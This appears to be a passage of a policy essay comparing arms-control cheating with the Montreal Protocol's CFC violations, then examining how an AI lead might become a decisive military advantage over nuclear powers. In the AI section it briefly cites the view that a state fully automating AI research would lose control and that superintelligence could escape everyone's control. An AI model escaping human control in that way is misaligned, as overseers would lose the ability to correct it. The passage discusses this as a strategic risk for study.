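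Fearon identifies a feedback loop in arming. A state that arms to deter its rival gets less out of the status quo, which makes war a little more tempting, so the rival needs more arms to deter it. The usual account of the security dilemma blames uncertainty about whether the other side wants to conquer anyone. Fearon's loop doesn't depend on that uncertainty, so two governments could understand each other perfectly and still have to spend heavily on arms to keep the peace.

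Bressler and colleagues add the effect of technology that favours attack. As attack gets easier, states need more arms to keep the peace, until peace becomes impossible. More surprisingly, they find that a very large offensive advantage can leave states better off on average than a moderate one, because the war is short and the winner no longer has to arm. That average includes the winner as well as the loser, so it offers little reassurance to a state that might be eliminated. They also stress that states do best when defence has a strong advantage.

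### A repeated game with a decisive win

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that a repeated prisoner's dilemma is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if one side can eliminate the other. In the earlier calculation, an even chance of crippling the victim made the threat of retaliation useless. That calculation assumed that victory brings no more per round than cheating a trusting partner does, but world domination might be worth a lot more.

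The following game is an illustration that drops this assumption. Let q be the probability that a state wins outright by defecting, and let V now stand for what the victor gets in every later round. If the attempt fails, the victim defects for ever and both sides get P. A state that keeps the agreement still gets R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that defects can expect

T + δ[qV + (1 − q)P]/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if the bracketed denominator below is positive and

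δ ≥ (T − R)/[(T − P) − q(V − P)].

With T = V = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side equals 0.5/(1 − q), the threshold found earlier for a betrayal that might cripple the victim.

For very patient states, cooperation depends on whether the average payoff after cheating is higher than R. Cooperation is impossible once q is at least (R − P)/(V − P). This threshold does not include T, so the immediate gain from cheating does not affect it. It depends instead on how much better ruling is than living under the agreement. If victory brought no more per round than mutual restraint, patient states could cooperate at any q below 1.

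The consequences of failure matter too. A failed attempt might lead to war instead of a return to ordinary rivalry. The last column below represents war as a payoff of −10 per round.

| Payoff to the victor per round (V) | Chance of victory that rules out cooperation, if failure brings 1 per round | The same, if failure brings −10 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 87% |
| 21 | 10% | 42% |
| 201 | 1% | 6% |

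If domination is worth 201, a 1 percent chance of getting it can undo an agreement between otherwise patient states. A credible threat of severe retaliation raises the chance an agreement can withstand to only about 6 percent. The table therefore supports some of the worry about AI, but its figures are based on the assumption that governments value domination very highly. That may not be true of a government that mostly wants to be safe and prosperous at home.

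The numbers also depend on several other assumptions. The victim notices cheating after one round, and slower detection would make cheating more attractive. A cheating state can win only at its first betrayal. In a real race, it might fail at first and still come out ahead a few years later, which would also favour cheating. Both states have the same payoffs and know q, and neither expects the other to cheat first. A state that did expect this might defect out of fear even where the formula allows cooperation.

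The game also keeps q the same in every round, which seems unlikely for an improving technology. If both governments expect q to pass the limit in exactly ten years, the agreement has a known last round, which can undermine it from the start. If they are unsure of the date, the effect is more like giving future rounds less weight.

In practice q is an estimate, and governments have often been too optimistic about quick victories. Bressler and colleagues list wars that leaders expected to be short but that turned into years of attrition, including the Austro-Hungarian invasion of Serbia in 1914, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Iraqi invasion of Iran in 1980. A state that makes the same mistake can break an agreement to pursue a decisive win it can't achieve.

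Patience can even make cheating more attractive, because a patient state cares more about the long period of dominance that would follow. In the game with V = 5, the total advantage of cheating over keeping the agreement is 2 + (4q − 2) × δ/(1 − δ). If q is three-quarters, this is 3 when δ is 0.5 and 11 when δ is 0.9.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, had already found something similar in a model of conflict over time. Inefficiency grew with how much the agents valued the future and with how effective conflict was.

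In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested a related idea in a laboratory. In their game, two rivals compete for a prize in every period. They can split it, but then both have to keep paying for arms. If either chooses to fight, the fight destroys part of that period's prize and eliminates the loser. The winner gets the whole prize from then on and no longer needs arms.

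The 72 players came from a subject pool at the University of California, Los Angeles. The prize was 100 points, each player spent 30 on arms, and a fight destroyed 30. If the players fought, a computer picked the winner, with each equally likely to win. With no second round, a player could expect 20 points if both split the prize and 5 if they fought. With a 75 percent chance of each further round, the expected totals were 80 points for splitting and 155 for fighting. A player who cared only about the expected total should have chosen to fight whenever the chance of another round was above one-third.

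| Chance of another round | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled peacefully |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 66% | 8% |

Fewer pairs settled than the individual choices might suggest, because either player could start a fight alone. The jump from 27 percent could not be chance, though the difference between 63 and 66 percent easily could be. The jump is also the opposite of the usual result. In an earlier experiment by Pedro Dal Bó with the same three probabilities, people playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when they were more likely to meet again.

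The players were playing for about $30, while a government deciding on war has far more at stake. Each player also made only one choice per match and faced a known, even chance of winning. A government that could lose its country might be much more cautious than the average player, and McBride and Skaperdas think caution may explain some of the players' choices.

Diplomats can also reduce what rivals stand to gain from a decisive victory, even if they can't rule one out, by lowering the cost of the arms needed to keep the peace. In this game, players should fight if the chance of another round exceeds 30/(30 + total arms costs), where the 30 is what a fight destroys. That threshold is one-third if arms cost each player 30, and it rises to 0.6 if they cost each player 10.

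## What did cheating on the CFC phase-out gain, and whom did it hurt?

If a country broke the rules on CFCs, its firms could save or make some money, but the ozone layer over every country, including its own, would recover slightly later. Cheating could not give a country anything like the advantage available in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, where one lucky fight could remove a rival for good.

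CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are cheap gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. They hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction and can then react with another, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Stratospheric ozone blocks ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and crop damage (Associated Press, 2018).

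Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The original text required industrialised countries only to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The parties soon tightened the schedule, so that industrialised countries had to stop by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

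### Why one violator does little damage

Ozone loss in any year depends on the CFCs that have built up in the air over decades, and very little on what one country released that year. CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in foam, stays in the air for about 50 years, and natural processes remove about 2 percent of it annually. In the mid-2010s its concentration was about 230 parts per trillion, or roughly 5.5 million tonnes, so these processes were removing something like 100,000 tonnes a year.

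Global CFC-11 emissions peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, according to Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. Their best estimate for the unexplained rise after 2012 is 13,000 tonnes a year, which would add about a quarter of one percent a year to the amount already in the air. Total emissions were still only 67,000 tonnes a year, so the concentration kept falling, though more slowly than before.

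A violator also can't direct the harm at a particular country. Winds carry the gas around the world within a year or two, so the violator's own citizens get some of the extra ultraviolet light. The harm is uneven because ozone loss is worst towards the poles, especially over Antarctica. People in southern Chile may well lose more from a tonne released in China than people in China do. But CFCs would still be a very poor way for a government to weaken a particular rival.

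The violator gets a cheaper chemical. If foam makers used 50,000 tonnes of illegal CFC-11 a year and saved $1,000 on each tonne (both figures are illustrative), they would save $50 million a year in total, less than a thousandth of one percent of China's annual economic output in the mid-2010s. Savings like these could tempt a small factory, but they wouldn't give the Chinese government any noticeable power over other states.

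### Smuggling in the 1990s

The phase-out created a black market. Americans with older cars and refrigerators still needed CFC-12, the usual coolant, after the legal supply began to shrink. The United States had also taxed CFCs since 1990 to speed up the phase-out. By 1995 the tax was $5.35 a pound, or about $160 on a standard 30-pound cylinder, so smuggling untaxed cylinders through customs was profitable.

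Smugglers could easily get CFCs, because developing countries could still make them legally and Russia had not stopped making them. Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because recycled CFCs could be imported legally. Others declared that a shipment was only passing through the country and then sold it there.

Estimates from the mid-1990s put the amount of CFCs smuggled into the United States at around 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. These figures are rough because nobody could count what customs officers missed. World CFC production had peaked at over a million tonnes a year, so the smuggled amount was perhaps 1 or 2 percent of that peak. At the 1995 tax rate, smuggling 10,000 tonnes evaded about $118 million in tax.

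The US Treasury lost that money, and firms that had invested in substitutes lost sales to smugglers. This resembles the hidden steel subsidy because the injured country could still do everything it could before. American customs officers seized shipments, and prosecutors took smugglers to court. In 1997 the parties agreed that every country should license its CFC imports and exports, which would let officials compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports.

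Illegal trade in the substances that the treaty controls has never fully stopped. The parties discussed better licensing and further measures against it in Kigali in November 2026. They could not agree on a decision and will discuss it again in 2027, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

### Russia's missed deadline

Unlike smugglers, Russia announced its violation in advance. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Poland and Bulgaria told the other parties that they would have trouble meeting the deadline of 1 January 1996. The Soviet economy had collapsed, and Russian chemical plants had little money for new equipment. The Protocol also classed Russia as an industrialised country, so it could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, which the parties had set up in 1990 to help developing countries pay for the change.

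The parties could have suspended Russia's rights under the treaty, but at their December 1995 meeting in Vienna they instead supported international aid with conditions. Russia had to report its data and restrict its CFC exports largely to other former Soviet republics. It objected to these terms, but it needed the money. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund that could help former communist countries, paid for factories to convert. In 1998 a group of donor governments agreed, through the World Bank, to pay Russia's remaining CFC producers to close. The producers stopped production at the end of 2000, nearly five years late.

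For those five years, Russia, one of the world's largest CFC producers, was in open breach, and some of its output reached the black market in the West. No other industrialised country went back to making CFCs in response. Doing so would have given it no protection and added to the damage over its own territory. Lipson's contrast between economic and security agreements fits this well. If Russia had announced in 1995 that it would keep a banned class of missiles for another five years, its partners would have had much more reason to keep theirs too.

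The donors' terms carried a risk, because a country that learns it can break a deadline and be paid to stop may be slower to meet the next one. The conditions on exports and reporting reduced that risk, and few other countries could have made the same excuse, since Russia's difficulties were so plain.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

CIRES (2021), an environmental research institute at the University of Colorado, calls the CFC-11 episode the first known substantive violation of the Protocol, though Russia's late closure makes that debatable. The CFC-11 case is still the better test of what happens when a violation is secret, because countries reported almost no production after 2010 and scientists had to discover the problem from atmospheric measurements.

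The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measures CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. The concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Montzka and colleagues had to work out whether somebody was releasing more of the gas or natural processes were removing less of it.

Two further observations pointed to new emissions. The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half, as it would if emissions in the north had increased. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases in autumn, when the air there carries a lot of pollution from Asia. This pattern did not appear before 2013.

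The 13,000 tonnes come from a simple model that divides the atmosphere into three boxes and calculates what emissions would produce the measured concentrations. In this model, emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016. More detailed simulations suggested that changing winds in the stratosphere might account for up to half the apparent increase. The extra emissions were therefore about 2 to 4 percent of the late-1980s peak.

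Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 without reporting it. Buildings and appliances held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008, and it leaks slowly from old foam. But leaks could explain the measurements only if the share escaping each year had doubled over 15 years, which the researchers thought improbable.

They could say only that the gas probably came from eastern Asia. A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. This kind of work uses stations close enough to catch individual plumes of pollution, and wind models that trace each plume to its origin. The trade publication *HVAC&R News* reported in *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* that the emissions came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

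In *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021), a review by the Protocol's scientific panel, Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues estimated that annual emissions from eastern China rose by about 7,000 tonnes. That was 60 percent of the global increase, plus or minus 40 percentage points. Few regions have stations that can trace such plumes, so the rest of the increase may have come from places that nobody was monitoring.

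By then the emissions had fallen again. NOAA (2021) reported that the global total dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000. The companion paper, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan and found that eastern China released about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, somewhat less than before the rise began.

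| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Legal production of CFCs ends worldwide, apart from small exemptions |
| 2013 | Global emissions of CFC-11 start to rise |
| May 2018 | Montzka and colleagues publish the discovery |
| May 2019 | Rigby and colleagues trace much of the rise to eastern China |
| 2019 | Emissions fall back to their earlier level |
| February 2021 | Two papers report the fall |

Researchers took about five years to publish evidence of the violation and another year to identify where much of it came from. Emissions then fell quickly, which suggests exposing it worked. Stephen Montzka said the Protocol appeared to have passed a major test.

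Exposure may not be the whole explanation, because some illegal plants may have cut production before the first paper came out. Chipperfield and colleagues note that eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, which factories often make along with CFC-11, dropped suddenly around 2016. Its emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make both, fell around 2017. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CFC-12 emissions have kept falling since, and presents the trend as evidence that China's phase-out succeeded.

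### What five years of undetected cheating cost

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that unreported production released between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes of CFC-11 from 2012 to 2019. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much CFC-11 old foam would have leaked anyway. They calculate that the emissions from unreported production will delay the return of ozone to its 1980 level by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica.

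Their global figures imply that every million tonnes of extra emissions delays global recovery by about three years. Spread evenly over the eight years, the extra emissions come to between 15,000 and 55,000 tonnes a year, so each year of cheating delayed recovery by between two weeks and two months. Cheating during the five-year wait for the first published evidence delayed it by roughly three to ten months.

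Some of the harm is still to come, because the new foam still holds CFC-11. Chipperfield and colleagues think the stock in eastern China could have grown by as much as 112,000 tonnes. If all of it escapes, the same ratio implies another four months of delay, spread over decades as the foam leaks.

These amounts are small on the timescale of ozone recovery. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept to current policies. The full report of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026. In November, NOAA (2026) said that weather had increased ozone loss that year but that long-term recovery was still on track.

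The countries that kept the agreement could not have tolerated the violation forever. Chipperfield and colleagues warn that the Antarctic ozone hole could have taken much longer to heal if emissions had stayed that high. But a government that learned of the violation in 2018 had years to investigate and negotiate before the damage became serious.

The Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from these legal uses are now helping to delay the recovery, so a country can harm the ozone layer without cheating.

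### What compliant countries could do in the meantime

A country that suspects a violation can keep complying while it looks for a remedy, because complying doesn't expose it to attack. It can also pressure the violator without making CFCs itself.

The Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading CFCs, and some products that contain them, with countries outside it. Those countries lost access to suppliers and customers in member countries, which gave them a reason to join. The parties can cut off a member's trade in the same way by suspending its privileges.

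The parties to the Montreal Protocol prefer to start with its non-compliance procedure, which they adopted provisionally in 1990. A country can report another country or itself, and the treaty's secretariat can also raise a case. A committee of ten members then looks for a solution and makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties, which can offer help, issue a warning or suspend privileges. Much of this work is routine. In November 2025 the parties adopted nine decisions that the committee had proposed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on UN environmental talks.

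Money is the usual inducement for developing countries, because a government that wants its share of the Multilateral Fund has a reason to stay in good standing. At Kigali the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years.

The response to the CFC-11 discovery relied more on persuasion than punishment. *Global CFC emissions now declining again as expected under the Montreal Protocol*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports that the parties called for immediate action and that China quickly announced renewed enforcement and inspections. According to *HVAC&R News*, China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties for companies that made the chemical.

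China could cooperate without admitting that it had broken its word, because the people making CFC-11 were breaking Chinese law too. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, suggesting that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11. It adds that the authorities had found and closed some illegal plants. The other parties needed the emissions to stop, which didn't require settling how much the Chinese government had known.

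The parties to the Montreal Protocol had less success closing the gaps in monitoring. After the episode, the atmospheric scientist Ray Weiss told the University of Bristol (2021) that the parties were taking steps to expand measurements in key regions. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, they still could not agree on the operating arrangements for new stations and adopted no decision on them. Governments would presumably have tried harder if they had expected the next hidden violation to threaten their survival.

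### Was the case easy only because substitutes were cheap?

A sceptic could say that this patience proves little. If firms could replace CFCs cheaply, few had reason to cheat, and almost any design will work for an agreement that hardly anyone wants to break.

This argument has considerable merit, although substitutes looked more expensive in 1987 than they do in hindsight. DuPont, the largest producer, did not announce until March 1988 that it would give up CFCs altogether. Some European producers suspected that their American competitors were further along with substitutes and would profit from a ban. They were worried about relative gains, but those gains were commercial, and European governments signed anyway.

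We can test the objection with 1988 figures from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency estimated that complying with the original Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at about $3,575 billion if other countries complied too and $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone. These estimates are rough and cover a very long period, but the gaps between them are large. If the benefits of American and foreign cuts are additive, the net payoffs to the United States are as follows, in billions of dollars.

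| | Other countries comply | Other countries don't |
|---|---|---|
| The United States complies | R: 3,554 | S: 1,352 |
| The United States doesn't | T: 2,202 | P: 0 |

The United States did better by complying whether the others complied (R is above T) or cheated (S is above P), so this wasn't a prisoner's dilemma or even an assurance game. The "sucker's payoff" (S), which the United States got by complying while the others cheated, was more than a trillion dollars better than having no agreement at all. Substitutes for CFCs would have had to cost about 65 times the estimate before the United States did better by cheating.

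Most countries had less to gain from acting alone. A country with one-hundredth of America's CFC use and one-hundredth of its potential harm would pay $210 million to comply, but its own cuts would be worth only about $137 million to its own citizens, because they would make so little difference to the atmosphere. It could therefore gain $73 million by cheating. This would cost the United States about $13.7 billion, only 0.4 percent of what it gets from the agreement.

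If substitutes cost ten times as much, the small country's gain from cheating would rise from $73 million to almost $2 billion, so the sceptic is right that cheap substitutes do much to keep countries compliant. But the loss to the United States would stay at $13.7 billion, because the damage to the ozone layer doesn't depend on the price of substitutes. In either case, the United States and its partners would gain by paying the small country to comply, which is roughly what the Multilateral Fund does.

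Cheap substitutes thus explain much of why so few countries cheated, and the others stayed in when some did because the cheating did them little harm. Both violations fit this explanation, since the substitute was too expensive for someone and the agreement survived. Russia could not easily afford the change, and Chinese foam makers evidently still found CFC-11 worth using after the ban.

The parties could even allow exceptions where good substitutes weren't ready, because no country had to fear what another might do with a few extra tonnes of CFCs. They let manufacturers keep using small quantities in asthma inhalers after 2010, and Chipperfield and colleagues note that these exemptions lasted until 2015.

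That tolerance has a limit, and the price of substitutes affects when countries reach it. One small violation costs the United States $13.7 billion, but a hundred would cost it $1,370 billion, more than a third of what it gains from full compliance. If substitutes had been very expensive, many small violations, each too minor to make any other country leave, might have gradually undermined the treaty.

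## How is a lead in AI supposed to become a decisive military advantage?

Nobody ever thought that a country could conquer its neighbours with banned refrigerants. Several prominent writers do think that a country with advanced enough AI could dominate every other state, and they give similar accounts of how. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine". It can be laid out in five steps:

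1. A state gets ahead of its rivals in AI.
2. Its AI systems take over most AI research, so progress speeds up and the lead grows.
3. The state uses these systems to invent new weapons or to break into enemy computer networks.
4. It produces and deploys the results on a large scale before its rivals can adapt.
5. The rivals can no longer retaliate, even with nuclear weapons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defends all five steps in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He writes that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a similar route in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but they mostly say what AI could do rather than what it will do. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND is more cautious still in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), his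 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, which draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He raised the possibility of a "decisive wonder weapon" and asked officials to plan for it.

A chain like this can sound more likely than it is. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening would be about 33 percent. But the steps aren't equally doubtful, and most of the disagreement is about the last one.

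The chain also depends on the state keeping control of its AI. Amadori and colleagues treat this assumption as the main difference between the dominance doctrine and the view that superintelligence would escape everyone's control. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would probably lose control if it fully automated AI research and ran it at full speed. If they are right, the fastest way to get a decisive lead would probably result in no state winning.

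### From better AI to faster research

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. A laboratory running 10,000 copies would have the equivalent of a million researchers. They point out that even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Assuming only a tenfold gain from a million extra researchers leaves plenty of room for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

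There is good evidence that AI can do more and more of the work. Amadori and colleagues cite measurements by the evaluator METR showing that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete alone was doubling every seven months, from 30 seconds in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The claim that research will keep accelerating once AI does nearly all of it is still conjecture. So is the claim that the leader would keep pulling away, since its rivals might copy or steal its methods.

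Faster AI research would then have to produce faster military research. Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead could do. By his account, the US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

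If military research went ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the same as the gap in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner also finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be enough. But at ten times the ordinary pace, three months would be worth only two and a half years. Military research would have to go 80 to 120 times faster for a three-month lead to match the Gulf War gap.

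Physical work makes such speeds hard to reach. Suppose design takes four-fifths of the time in a weapons project, and building and testing prototypes takes the rest. If AI made design ten times faster but didn't speed up the rest, the whole project would go only 3.6 times faster, and a lead of two or three years would be worth 7 to 11 years of work at the original pace. Even instant design would make the project only five times faster. Engineers could shorten the physical work by simulating some tests and running others in parallel, but a state may hesitate to stake its survival on a weapon tested mainly on a computer.

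The Gulf War is also a limited precedent. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition chose to stop once it had freed Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

### Cyber weapons

Software is the most likely exception to these delays, because a state can copy a hacking tool in seconds and use it without building a factory. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, all as good as the top 1 percent of humans. His example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave an enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. On its own, such an attack would not disable the enemy's missiles.

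Aschenbrenner's claim about "mere months" also relies partly on hacking. He suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down the armed forces of states that lack such systems, even before being widely deployed.

The evidence for this step is better than for most others. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much the model had improved at finding them in practice. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes Mythos as a sign that AI could help an attacker confuse or delay a country's early-warning systems, though he thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack them outright.

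Disabling a nuclear power's armed forces takes much more than finding flaws in software. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon expects damage to command networks to be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the networks recovered. AI that finds flaws can also help defenders repair them. Fearon adds that if both sides have broken into each other's systems, neither can be sure its own weapons will work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

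### From designs to deployed forces

Most other weapons need factories, trained crews and supply lines, which Fearon expects to slow down even a superintelligent designer. An AI might have a brilliant plan for a swarm of drones, but carrying it out would still take thousands of smaller decisions, many of them involving officials, firms and military services with conflicting interests. Mitre notes that in past military innovations, adopting a technology well has mattered more than discovering it first. The state with the best AI may therefore not gain the most from it.

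Aschenbrenner thinks robots would remove much of this obstacle, since robot factories could build more robot factories and then turn out "billions of drones". He concedes unknown frictions could slow this down. Nobody has built a factory that can reproduce itself, so this is the most speculative way to complete the step.

Pimpale argues that much of the cost of military hardware comes from office work, such as engineering, contracts and compliance. If AI did this work, the cost of developing and making the hardware could fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s, and a state with a large lead could afford satellite networks and missile defences that nobody can afford now. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or on progress in robotics.

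As evidence, he breaks down the spending of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of it, and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the direct cost of what the companies sell, including materials, components and factory labour.

These figures support a large saving, but not obviously a tenfold one. If AI eliminated the first two categories, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold reduction, the companies would also have to cut their direct costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that many of these direct costs are hidden office work too. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. He may be right, but the argument then depends on the same savings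 all along the supply chain.

Pimpale's example of missile defence has a similar gap. It uses the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a bad investment. He then supposes that AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000, which makes defence the better investment. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor cost $1 million, the same as the missile. The defender would still need extra interceptors to cover misses and decoys.

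A tenfold saving would still matter. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in November 2025 and published the interview in March 2026. Winter-Levy mentioned a possible American missile defence system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, though not Russia's. At a tenth of the price, the system would cost about $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford.

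Estimates of how long this would take are rough. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that going from a sufficient AI lead to the ability to disarm a nuclear rival would take two to five years, and he thinks only the United States or China could attempt it. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that even the Trump administration's estimate for Golden Dome, the American missile defence project, was three years, which it calls generous. A rival could use those years to build more warheads or sabotage the project.

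### Large and decisive advantages

A state could complete the first four steps and still not dominate the world. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state can subdue its adversaries in many ways but cannot disrupt nuclear deterrence. With a "strategic monopoly", it can also overcome deterrence, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power.

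A country that won the AI race but couldn't disable its rivals' nuclear weapons would still have a very large advantage. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider what would happen if the United States lost the race to such a country. The winner might expand in places like the South China Sea, and could expect to prevail in proxy wars because the United States wouldn't risk its own cities over a distant conflict. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States could no longer police the globe but could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

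Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about what is at stake. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, and they still can't make it give up anything it really cares about.

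The comparison has limits, because North Korea's rivals have had good reasons to avoid war besides its nuclear weapons. North Korea can bombard Seoul with conventional weapons, and China doesn't want it to collapse. But the comparison shows that a huge lead in wealth and technology doesn't necessarily bring control over a small state.

Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally have no such protection. For them, the chain could end at the fourth step, and a "large" advantage could be decisive enough. Between nuclear powers, whether a lead becomes decisive depends almost entirely on the fifth step. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise concludes that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities.

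### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that superintelligence would let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones to sabotage weapons on the ground, and cheap interceptors to outnumber any remaining missiles. He presents these as plausible extensions of existing technology and doesn't calculate how well they would work.

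Lalwani describes three ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate. An attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also cut off the leaders who would order retaliation from the forces that would carry it out, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. She and Winter-Levy see serious obstacles to all three.

Submarines are the hardest targets for a first strike. The oceans are vast and noisy, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many sensors. But a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could lose most of its large cities. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

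Submarines have been easier to find in the past. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says this never gave the United States the ability to disarm the Soviet Union. But the episode shows that a nuclear power can be slow to notice that its most trusted weapons have become vulnerable.

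A state that does notice can respond in many ways, some of them cheap. Even with much worse AI than its rival, it could build decoys, hide mobile missile launchers under netting or move them more often. It can also prepare to retaliate even if an attack kills its leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union had a system designed to trigger retaliation automatically.

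AI may help a state hide its weapons as much as it helps an enemy find them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the argument of RAND's Edward Geist that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective and so helps nuclear deterrence survive. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the phrase but list the machine as a possible superweapon. Both could be right, because a state could use deception to conceal both an attack and the weapons it would use to retaliate. An attacker trying to destroy all of those weapons would have to see through every deception.

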